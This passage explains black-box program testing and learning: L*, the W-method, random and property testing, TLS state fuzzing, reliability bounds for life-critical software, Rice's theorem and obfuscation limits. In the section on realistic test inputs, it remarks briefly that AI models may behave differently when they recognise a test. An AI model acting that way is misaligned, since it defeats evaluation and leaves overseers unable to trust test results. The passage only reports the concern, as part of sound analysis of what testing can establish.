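In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an efficient method for choosing those queries. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query is a single string, for which the box outputs "yes" or "no". In an equivalence query, the tester proposes a complete machine to a teacher who knows the right one. The teacher either confirms that the proposal is correct or returns a counterexample, a string for which the proposed machine and the box give different outputs.

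The tester keeps the results in an observation table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each cell holds the box's reply to the prefix followed by the suffix. The upper rows stand for the states found so far. The lower rows cover every string formed by adding one symbol to an upper prefix, except strings that already label an upper row. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gets different replies after them. Prefixes with the same row may still lead to different states.

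Before proposing a machine, the tester makes sure that the table has two properties:

- It is closed if every lower row matches some upper row, so that each step from a known state leads to a known state. If a lower row has no match, the tester moves it to the upper part.
- It is consistent if any two matching upper rows still match after the same symbol is added to both prefixes. If they don't, the tester adds a column that separates them.

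The proposed machine has one state for each distinct upper row. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the tester adds it and all its prefixes to the upper rows, then repairs the table again.

*Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) works through an example with a four-state machine that accepts a string if it contains an even number of each of two symbols. The run below uses 0 and 1 as the symbols.

1. The tester queries the empty string, 0 and 1, and gets "yes", "no" and "no". Only the empty string is in the upper part, so the table is not closed. The tester moves 0 up and queries 00 ("yes") and 01 ("no").
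2. The table is now closed and consistent, and gives a machine with two states. In this machine a 0 switches between "yes" and "no", while a 1 always leads to "no". The teacher returns 11, which the box accepts and the proposed machine rejects.
3. The tester adds 1 and 11 to the upper rows. The rows for 0 and 1 match, but 00 gets "yes" and 10 gets "no", so the table is not consistent. The tester adds a column for the suffix 0.
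4. Three different rows now give a machine with three states. The teacher returns 011, which this machine accepts and the box rejects.
5. The tester adds 01 and 011. The rows for 1 and 01 match, but 11 gets "yes" and 011 gets "no". A column for the suffix 1 separates them and gives four states. The teacher confirms the machine.

This is the final table, with matching rows combined:

| Prefixes | Reply to the prefix alone | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 | Number of 0s and 1s |
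|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, 00, 11, 0110 | yes | no | no | both even |
| 0, 011, 110 | no | yes | no | odd 0s, even 1s |
| 1, 010, 111 | no | no | yes | even 0s, odd 1s |
| 01, 10, 0111 | no | no | no | both odd |

The tester has queried 27 different strings and proposed three machines. L* finds four states and the steps between them. The last column, which describes those states in terms of even and odd, is a human interpretation.

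For a machine with *n* states, the tester makes at most *n* proposals, because every counterexample adds at least one new kind of row and there are never more kinds of row than states. According to the lecture notes *DFA learning*, the total number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

### When no teacher knows the answer

Without equivalence queries, the number of queries needed becomes exponential again. Moore's combination lock outputs "closed" for almost every string, so L* soon produces a one-state machine that is always closed. A teacher would respond with a string that opens the lock, revealing the combination, but a tester with only membership queries has to search for it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares what testers can learn from several kinds of query. Angluin later proved that equivalence queries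 alone are also not enough to identify every finite-state machine in polynomial time.

A teacher who can answer equivalence queries must already know the machine, and a tester of a real black box has no such teacher. In a 2017 review, parts of which D'Souza reprints, the computer scientist Frits Vaandrager credits Doron Peled and colleagues with seeing how to use Angluin's framework without one. The tester compares the proposed machine with the box on a finite list of inputs. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the tester accepts the proposed machine, so the quality of the result depends on the list.

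### The W-method

*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) uses a turnstile to show what the list has to contain. The turnstile starts locked. A coin unlocks it without a visible response, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again. A second coin before the push should change nothing, but in a faulty turnstile it locks it again.

Suppose the tester tries push, coin–coin and coin–push, resetting the turnstile between tests. Together these tests use every step in the turnstile's diagram, but the faulty turnstile passes them all. The sequence coin–coin–push exposes the fault, because the final push shows which state the second coin led to.

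M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently developed this idea into what is now the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the list of tests as

*P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*

Each test joins one sequence from each of three sets. The first set, *P*, contains a sequence that reaches each state of the proposed machine. The second contains every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs. The third, *W*, contains sequences that tell the machine's states apart. If the box has at most *k* more states than the proposed machine and passes every test, the two agree on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

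Suppose the proposed machine has *n* states, no two of them equivalent. The proof first shows that if the box passes the tests, the sequences in *P* reach *n* different states of the box, so at most *k* others remain. A shortest route from those *n* states to any of the others enters a new state at every step, so the tester needs at most *k* further inputs to reach any of them. The tester then applies one more input followed by *W* to check where each input leads from each state.

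For the turnstile, *P* consists of the empty sequence and a single coin, and *W* consists of a single push. With *k* = 0, the method needs three tests: push–push, coin–push–push and coin–coin–push. Each extra state doubles the number of tests, so the total is 3 × 2^*k*. Allowing for ten extra states takes 3,072 tests, and allowing for twenty takes more than three million. The number grows faster for machines with more possible inputs, because each extra state multiplies it by roughly the number of inputs.

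L* also shows why the tester should allow for extra states. With *k* = 0, the W-method only repeats queries already in the table, so in D'Souza's example the tester would have accepted the two-state machine from step 2. With *k* = 1, the tester tries six new strings, and three of them (10, 11 and 010) reveal the mistake. This was not guaranteed, because the box has two more states than the proposed machine and *k* = 1 allows for only one.

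*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the box. Testers rarely have good grounds for choosing a small number. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) note that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its states. They propose assuming instead that the tester can reach every state of the box by a sequence from *P* followed by at most *k* inputs. If *P* contains four sequences and there are ten possible inputs, a box that satisfies this assumption with *k* = 2 can have about 400 states, whereas the older guarantee covers only boxes with up to six.

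Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method and several related methods already detect every fault under the new assumption, so the same tests provide a much stronger guarantee. These tests still fail on a long combination lock, because its final state is many steps away from anything the tester has found. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends such guarantees beyond ordinary finite-state machines.

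Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by guessing which inputs matter. In their example, a coffee machine has four inputs, but tea and espresso have no effect in the model learned so far. Leaving these two out of the middle part of each test cuts the list from 112 tests to 12. A counterexample might need one of them, so they combine several ways of shortening the list and increasingly use those that have already found counterexamples. The gain was limited for small and medium-sized models, but they could learn large industrial models that earlier methods could not handle.

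### Random tests and approximate answers

A tester who doesn't want to assume a limit on size can draw test strings at random, but this guarantees only that the proposed machine is probably right about most inputs.

Suppose the tester wants to be wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, and accepts a probability δ that this fails. For the *i*-th proposed machine, it is enough to test

(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2) / ε

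random strings. A machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes *q* tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*q*, which is less than *e*^(−ε*q*). The formula makes this δ/2^*i*, and these probabilities add up to at most δ however many machines the tester proposes. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the first three proposals need 369, 439 and 508 strings.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, but the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test strings. Suppose a lock has an eight-digit combination and the tester draws eight-digit strings at random. A machine that always replies "closed" is wrong about only one string in 100 million, so it will pass easily, even though it doesn't help anyone open the lock.

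### Checking one property

Checking whether a program has a certain property can take far fewer queries than reconstructing the whole program. The best-known example is a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1990. In its simplest form, it applies to programs that take a string of *n* bits and return one bit. Such a program is linear if it returns the parity of some fixed selection of the input bits. The sum *x* + *y* of two bit strings has a 1 wherever *x* and *y* differ.

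The tester picks *x* and *y* at random and checks whether *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), where *f* is the function the program computes. The check always passes if *f* is linear. If *f* differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each check fails with probability at least ε.

This bound comes from later work by Mihir Bellare and colleagues, and the proof is short. For each linear function *S*, let *c*_*S* be the share of inputs on which *f* agrees with *S*, minus the share on which it disagrees. The probability of passing one round is (1 + Σ*c*_*S*³)/2. Because the squares of the *c*_*S* add up to 1, the sum of their cubes is no more than the largest *c*_*S*, which is at most 1 − 2ε because even the closest linear function differs from *f* on at least a share ε of inputs. The probability of passing is therefore at most 1 − ε.

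To detect a difference of 1% with 95% probability, the tester needs 299 rounds, or 897 queries, whether the input has twenty bits or a million. Identifying which linear function a program computes on million-bit inputs takes at least a million queries, because there are 2^1,000,000 candidates and each reply provides only one bit of information.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to get correct answers from a slightly faulty program. To find the right value for *x*, the tester picks a random string *r* and calculates *f*(*x* + *r*) + *f*(*r*). Each of these two inputs is random on its own, so if *f* is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with different values of *r* and taking the majority answer makes a mistake very unlikely, even if the program always fails on *x*. The method depends on an equation that connects the program's answers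 to different inputs, and most specifications don't provide one.

### Finding flaws in TLS

*Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) used a version of L* to look for security flaws in nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and server exchange messages to agree on encryption keys. A server that accepts these messages in the wrong order may skip a security step.

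A real TLS message contains random values and cryptographic calculations, so the researchers built a program to translate between real messages and a small set of abstract inputs. They used eight inputs for the main tests, such as "finished" and "application data". They used the free software library LearnLib to choose the queries, and a modified W-method with *k* = 2 to test the proposed machines. The table shows some of the results for servers.

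| Implementation | States | Time (hours:minutes) | Membership queries | Queries to test proposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 0:06 | 350 | 902 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 0:45 | 1,370 | 5,613 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 0:09 | 456 | 1,347 |
| Java Secure Socket Extension 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 0:41 | 584 | 2,458 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 0:18 | 392 | 517 |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 8:16 | 584 | 26,353 |

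Testing the proposed machines took more queries than building them, in one case 45 times as many. De Ruiter and Poll had already reduced the number of test queries by not extending any test that had closed the connection, since a closed connection stays closed. For a larger set of inputs to GnuTLS, this cut test queries from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from more than four hours to 27 minutes. It helped much less with RSA BSAFE for C, which did not close the connection at the end of the protocol.

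The researchers found new flaws in three of the nine programs. In Java's implementation, the learned machine had two paths to a successful exchange of data instead of one. On the extra path, the client left out the message that switches on encryption, and the server then accepted unencrypted data. In GnuTLS, a certain message sent during the handshake erased the record both sides use to check that nobody has altered their earlier messages. The extra states this caused were gone from the later version, which helped confirm the repair.

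The researchers, not L*, identified these as flaws. They inspected each learned machine for unexpected paths and superfluous states, then investigated their causes. Every implementation produced a different machine, and many of the differences were harmless variations in error messages.

Their method also misses some faults. De Ruiter and Poll give the example of a backdoor that opens when somebody sends a particular message 100 times. A program needs about 100 extra states to count that far, and the tests allowed for two. The method misses mistakes in how a program reads the contents of a message, because the abstract inputs leave those contents out. When OpenSSL stored certain messages to answer after the handshake, no finite machine could describe its behaviour, so the researchers removed those messages from the inputs.

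Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, applied the approach to live servers. Angluin's theory assumes that the same inputs always get the same reply after a reset, but a website may pass successive connections to different computers, and replies may arrive late. When a repeated sequence got a different reply, the researchers sent it seven times and kept the most common result. To avoid overloading the servers, they stored replies and reused them, which covered 99.79% of the learner's requests on average.

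The researchers started with 7,337 domains whose owners generally welcome security research and obtained 1,304 state machines. To test each proposed machine, they relied mainly on random sequences, 42,000 for each state, rather than the W-method. Eleven domains let an attacker bypass the check on earlier handshake messages. Two others reacted to malformed messages in ways that could help an attacker decrypt traffic.

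### Faster algorithms

The original L* makes many unnecessary queries, because it fills every cell of the table and adds every prefix of a counterexample as a row. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed that one well-chosen suffix of the counterexample is enough, and that a binary search can find it. The TTT algorithm, which Maehren and colleagues used, builds on this idea. For a machine with *n* states and *m* inputs, and a longest counterexample of length *ℓ*, its number of membership queries grows in proportion to

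*mn*² + *n* log *ℓ*

Long counterexamples therefore add little. One with a million symbols needs only about twenty queries to process.

A newer algorithm, L#, has the same bound but replaces the table with a tree of everything the tester has observed. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes L# and analyses it in the proof-checking system Agda. The tester keeps a "basis" of input sequences known to lead to different states, and a "frontier" of sequences one input longer. If the observations show that a frontier sequence leads to a different state from every sequence in the basis, the tester adds it to the basis.

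The tree also helps with related problems. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) looks for the smallest machine that accepts one set of strings and rejects another, and that may accept or reject any other string. Its algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 test problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for a version based on L*. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) builds knowledge about errors into L#, somewhat as de Ruiter and Poll used closed connections. Its test cases include 33 components of ASML's chip-making machines.

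All these methods need a manageable number of possible inputs. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) handles infinitely many, such as all whole numbers, by grouping inputs and using counterexamples to refine the groups. It proves a lower bound on the number of equivalence queries needed in the worst case, but in its experiments the algorithm typically needed far fewer queries than the theoretical bounds.

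### Neural networks and language models

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L* to recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state. They trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified every example in its test set correctly. L* still found mistakes, such as "25.net", which the network accepted although it has no @ sign. The method was only partly black-box, because the researchers used the network's internal states to look for counterexamples.

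Large language models are harder to describe with a finite-state machine because they return probabilities for the next word, and almost any change to the earlier text slightly changes those probabilities. Hardly any two rows of an observation table would be identical, so L* would keep adding states. In 2024 Matías Carrasco, Franz Mayr, Sergio Yovine and colleagues made the problem smaller by restricting what a language model could generate, and treated probabilities as equal if they were similar enough. They could then learn a finite-state machine with probabilities attached.

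A different approach is to look for rows that are approximately weighted sums of other rows. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty reported that a fairly small set of rows was enough to approximate the rest for a wide range of modern language models. Their tables have a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation, and the cells contain numbers derived from the model's probabilities. They also generated a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

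In a second paper that year, they proved that an efficient algorithm can learn an approximate copy of any model with this structure from queries that return such numbers. Like Angluin's result, the proof relies on a limit on the rows of a table, but it limits how many are independent rather than how many are different. The tester also has to see the probabilities behind each word, not just the text of a reply.

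## What tests can prove and what reading the code adds, from 1993 to today

An airline mainly wants to know how often its flight-control software will fail. Like most people who rely on a program, it doesn't need a reconstruction of the software. The simplest evidence of reliability is a long series of tests without a failure, and a short calculation shows how much such a series can establish.

### The 3/N bound

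The calculation resembles the one for random test strings. If a program fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *N* tests in a row with probability at most *e*^(−*pN*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, a program with a failure rate above 3/*N* has less than a 5% chance of passing all *N* tests. After *N* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1%.

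The 95% means that if a program's true failure rate is above 3/*N*, the tester will wrongly accept it at most one time in twenty. The probability that a particular program is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the tests.

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate, *T* hours without a failure give an upper limit on that rate of about 3/*T* per hour.

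| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 |
| 1 in a trillion hours | 3 trillion | 340 million |

Engineers do set requirements like the last two. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil aircraft, although the official figure excluded software faults. It also cites a limit of one failure per trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. The aircraft limit is less extreme than it looks. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

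Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years to support the aircraft figure.

### Why cleverer testing did not close the gap

Two papers in 1993 argued that no available method could show that software was as reliable as life-critical systems require. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, begins by treating the program as a black box. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. To have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

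Testers can sometimes run a program faster than it runs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester who checks ten inputs a second would expect to wait for the first failure of a program that just meets this requirement. The wait is more than a million years if the program normally receives ten inputs a second, 32 years if it receives one an hour, and 16 days if it receives one a month. Flight control programs receive inputs frequently, so their tests would fall near the long end of this range. Programs that receive fewer inputs usually do more work on each, so each test takes longer.

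Another idea is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but merely finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the figure in the table is a coincidence.)

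Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. The remaining faults are harder to find and less worth finding. In their data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

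A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, testers can measure each one's failure rate and multiply to estimate how often they fail together. For example, if each fails on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet can make mistakes on the same ones.

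Seeing few shared failures in testing does not prove that versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failure. A tester who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

### What earlier evidence can add

The obvious reply is that nobody meets a new aircraft computer in complete ignorance. Its makers may have built similar ones, used careful methods and proved parts of the design correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, and use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new data, to calculate how much it helps. If *t*₀ is the length of a test without failures, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is

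((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

where *a* and *b* describe the observer's beliefs before the test. With *a* = 1, there is an even chance that the program will run for at least another *b* + *t*₀ hours. The number *b* thus acts as a credit of failure-free hours for everything the observer already knew.

An observer who starts with no confidence in a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failing. If the observer starts with confidence equivalent to a million failure-free hours, they can give even odds on the next 1,001,000 hours after the same test. This greater confidence may be justified, but almost none of it comes from the test.

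A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that the next product will fall short, even if it resembles the others. Proofs can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought the result would still fall well short of the highest requirements.

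Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, with two changes. First, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, for example, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million each time it had to act. At one simulated emergency per second, 30 million tests take less than a year. Second, as the number of tests becomes less of a limit, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the testers can always recognise a wrong output.

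The other change was a greater interest in the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. Careful design and proof are more naturally evidence for this than for any particular failure rate. It can also be more useful, because in the Bayesian formula the chance of survival falls towards zero as *t* grows, however long the test was. Somebody who is justifiably 90% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, which matches the figure for the aircraft fleet. But the 90% is hard to justify. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

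*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Some engineers prefer to avoid numbers altogether. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation showing low confidence in a system before it enters service is a benefit of the method. Later writers attributed to them fixed limits on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They reject such limits because what testing can establish depends on the system and the testing budget.

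### Tests that resemble real use

Like the guarantee from random test strings, the 3/*N* bound holds only for inputs that arrive as they did in the tests. The parity program whose counter sticks at 255 will pass a million tests if each test restarts it and sends at most 200 symbols. The tester will then report a failure rate below three in a million, but a customer who leaves the program running will get wrong answers once the counter sticks.

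A tester who knows roughly how use will differ from testing can adjust the bound. Suppose no input is more than *m* times as common in use as it was in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most *m* times the rate in testing, so the limit becomes 3*m*/*N*. If use includes inputs that the tests could never produce, *m* is infinite and the bound no longer limits the failure rate. Opponents who search for a weakness, as KataGo's did, can make a rare input common. The bound is also doubtful for AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

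Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. Moore's theorem about larger machines implies that even a perfectly representative record cannot rule out a fault that appears one step later.

### Rice's theorem

Someone reading the code may immediately see a fault that a million tests would miss, such as a line that makes the program crash when it receives the number 73,194,402. But Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis, and published in 1953, that there is no general method for determining a program's behaviour from its code. Such a method would make most testing unnecessary.

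*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) states Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on behaviour, so that two programs with the same outputs for every input either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem applies to programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on memory or running time.

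Reporting parity correctly is such a property. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a short proof by self-reference, which applies to parity as follows.

1. Suppose there were a checker that took the code of any program and always replied correctly whether the program reports parity correctly.
2. Write a program that first obtains a copy of its own code and gives it to the checker. (A standard result, the recursion theorem, guarantees that programs can do this.)
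3. If the checker replies "correct", the program returns "odd" for every input. If the checker replies "incorrect", the program reports parity correctly.
4. Either reply is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property if the two behaviours in step 3 are replaced with one program that has the property and one that lacks it. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, gives a different proof, checked by computer, that starts from the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. It then follows as a special case that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

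Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always decides a question about behaviour correctly for all programs. A checker may still work for most of the programs people write and return "don't know" for the rest. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to decide. If a program has a fixed, finite number of states, a checker with its full state diagram can compare it with a specification using Moore's sorting procedure.

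### Confirming a property without being able to refute it

For some questions, testing can prove that the answer is yes but not that it is no. For example, a tester can show that a program returns something for the input 7 by running it until it does. If nothing has come back yet, no amount of waiting can rule out a later output.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. Under the theorem, if someone can confirm a property of a program's behaviour from its code, using a method that works for every program, then a finite list of inputs and outputs is always enough to confirm it. For example, someone with the code can confirm that a program returns "odd" for the input 1, because that one output is enough. No such method can confirm that a program returns an output for every input, because any finite list of inputs and outputs also fits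 a program that runs forever on some other input.

A tester without the code can do equally well by running many queries side by side and waiting for one of the decisive lists to appear. So for programs that may run forever, having the code gives no advantage in deciding or confirming a property of their behaviour, as long as time does not matter.

Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1957 that when every program under consideration is guaranteed to reply to every input, having the code still offers no advantage in deciding whether a program has a property. In 1958, however, Richard Friedberg found a property of such programs that someone can confirm with the code but not from the outputs alone.

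*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) presents a version of Friedberg's example. Each program produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A sequence has the property if it consists entirely of 0s, or if it begins with *n* 0s and then a 1, and some program shorter than log₂ *n* − 1 bits produces a sequence with the same beginning.

Suppose a tester has read a million 0s. If the next symbol is a 1, there may be no short enough program that produces that beginning, so the tester cannot yet confirm the property. The same is true after any number of 0s. But if the tester also knows that some program of at most 10 bits produces the sequence, reading 4,096 symbols is enough. If all of them are 0s and a 1 ever follows, *n* is at least 4,096, so the limit is at least 11 bits and that program is short enough. If a 1 appears among the 4,096 symbols,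 the tester can run all the short enough programs in parallel and see whether one of them produces that beginning.

The tester used only a limit on the program's length, never its text. Hoyrup and Rojas proved more generally that, for deciding or confirming a property of behaviour, having the program is exactly as useful as having its behaviour and any upper bound on that behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The result covers programs that may run forever and programs that always reply. It can fail for more complicated tasks, or when the person reading the code has a hypothetical device that solves problems no computer can.

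Moore, too, had to assume a limit on a machine's size before experiments could identify it. In both cases the limit leaves a finite list of candidates. But it has no practical use in Friedberg's example, because a limit of 1,000 bits would require the tester to read 2^1002 symbols. None of these theorems limits time, and when time is limited, code can reveal much more.

### A pair of programs that any code exposes

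Programmers who want to keep their methods secret sometimes obfuscate their code, rewriting it so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ideally, the obfuscated code would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone could efficiently work out from the code, they could also efficiently work out from queries alone. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs.

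Their proof uses two programs that share two secrets, α and β. Each secret is a random string of *k* bits.

1. The first program, *C*, works like a combination lock. For the input α it returns β, and for any other input it returns *k* zeros.
2. The second program, *D*, takes the code of another program as its input. It runs that code on α for a limited number of steps, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.
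3. A dummy program, *Z*, returns *k* zeros for every input.

Suppose a tester receives *D* together with either *C* or *Z*, and has to say which. A tester limited to queries will see only zeros from the lock unless they guess α. *D* doesn't help, because it returns 1 only for a program that returns β for the input α, and the tester knows neither secret. If *k* is 128, a tester who sent a billion queries a second for 14 billion years would have roughly one chance in 800 billion of seeing anything but zeros.

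A tester who has the code for both programs gives the first program's code to the second, *D*, which runs it on α. If the code came from *C*, the result is β and *D* returns 1. If it came from *Z*, *D* returns 0, unless β is all zeros. The tester does not need to understand either program. Scrambling makes no difference, because scrambled code for *C* still returns β for α and scrambled code for *D* still checks for β.

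The advantage comes from having a compact object that produces all of *C*'s outputs and that the tester can hand to another program. Queries yield only one output at a time. *C* has to be something like a lock, because if a tester could reconstruct it from queries, as L* reconstructs small finite-state machines, the tester could give the reconstruction to *D* instead.

Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one by adding an input bit that selects which to run. Anyone with the combined code can set that bit to 0 in one copy and 1 in another, then run the second copy with the first as its input.

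Circuits need another step because a circuit is a fixed network of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits, so the scrambled code of *C* may be too long to fit into *D*. Barak and colleagues therefore replace *D* with a circuit that gives out α in encrypted form, one bit at a time; performs single logical operations on encrypted bits and returns the encrypted result; and returns α itself if it receives an encrypted β. Someone with the code of *C* can follow it gate by gate, using the new circuit for each operation, until they get the encrypted β. Someone who can only query *C* can't do this because they don't have its gates.

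If one more lock returns the rest of the secrets to anyone who enters α, a fast procedure can recover the original source code exactly from any efficient code that behaves like the original circuit, however scrambled. But no efficient procedure limited to queries can learn even one particular bit of that source code better than by guessing. This version of the result assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The simpler conclusion that no efficient obfuscator works for all circuits needs no assumption, because such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

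Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived. It shows that some programs cannot be reduced to black boxes, but not how many ordinary programs can be. A lookup table of every output, for instance, reveals nothing that queries could not, but for a circuit with 100 input bits it would have 2^100 entries. The proof also does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. Barak and colleagues defined one that requires only that scrambled versions of two equivalent circuits of the same size look alike, and in 2013 other cryptographers proposed a way to achieve it.

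### The black-box hypothesis

Barak and colleagues also asked whether something like Rice's theorem holds for circuits. A circuit with *n* input bits has only 2^*n* possible inputs, so anyone can decide any property of its behaviour by trying every input. The question is which properties an algorithm can decide quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

Some properties of a circuit's behaviour are easy to decide. A single query shows whether a circuit returns 0 when every input bit is 0, so this example doesn't show that reading the code helps. The black-box hypothesis says that if a fast algorithm, possibly using random choices, can decide a property of behaviour from a circuit's code, then a fast algorithm can also decide it from queries and an upper limit on the circuit's size.

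The obvious candidate for a counterexample is Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a circuit returns 1 for at least one input. A tester who can only query the circuit may have to try nearly all 2^*n* possible inputs. Having the code may not help much. Consider a circuit that takes two numbers and returns 1 if their product is a particular 600-digit number and the first lies between 2 and some limit. The code makes it clear what the circuit computes, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 means deciding whether the 600-digit number has a factor in that range, and much modern encryption relies on the difficulty of such problems.

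If the hypothesis is true, Circuit-SAT has no fast algorithm, and P is therefore different from NP. Proving the hypothesis would settle the best-known open question in computer science, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Barak and colleagues disproved a variant of the hypothesis, assuming that one-way functions exist. In this variant, the algorithm only has to be right for circuits in a particular family. The counterexample is their own family of leaky circuits, whose code reveals a hidden bit that queries do not. This doesn't refute the original hypothesis, because an algorithm may have no fast way to tell whether an arbitrary circuit belongs to the family.

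Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, conjectured that the hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT is at least somewhat easy, and proved this for an important class of properties. A simple member of the class is whether a circuit returns 1 for an odd number of inputs. With queries alone, a tester has to try every input, because the last one could change the answer. Suppose, though, that a fast algorithm could decide this property from code. It would also solve Circuit-SAT:

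1. Take the circuit in question and add random restrictions on its inputs. By a theorem of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, a short list of such restricted circuits has at least an even chance of including one that returns 1 for exactly one input, provided the original returns 1 for any.
2. Apply the algorithm to each circuit on the list.
3. If it ever replies "odd", the original circuit returns 1 for some input. If the original never returns 1, neither do the restricted circuits, and the reply is always "even". Repeating the procedure makes a mistake very unlikely.

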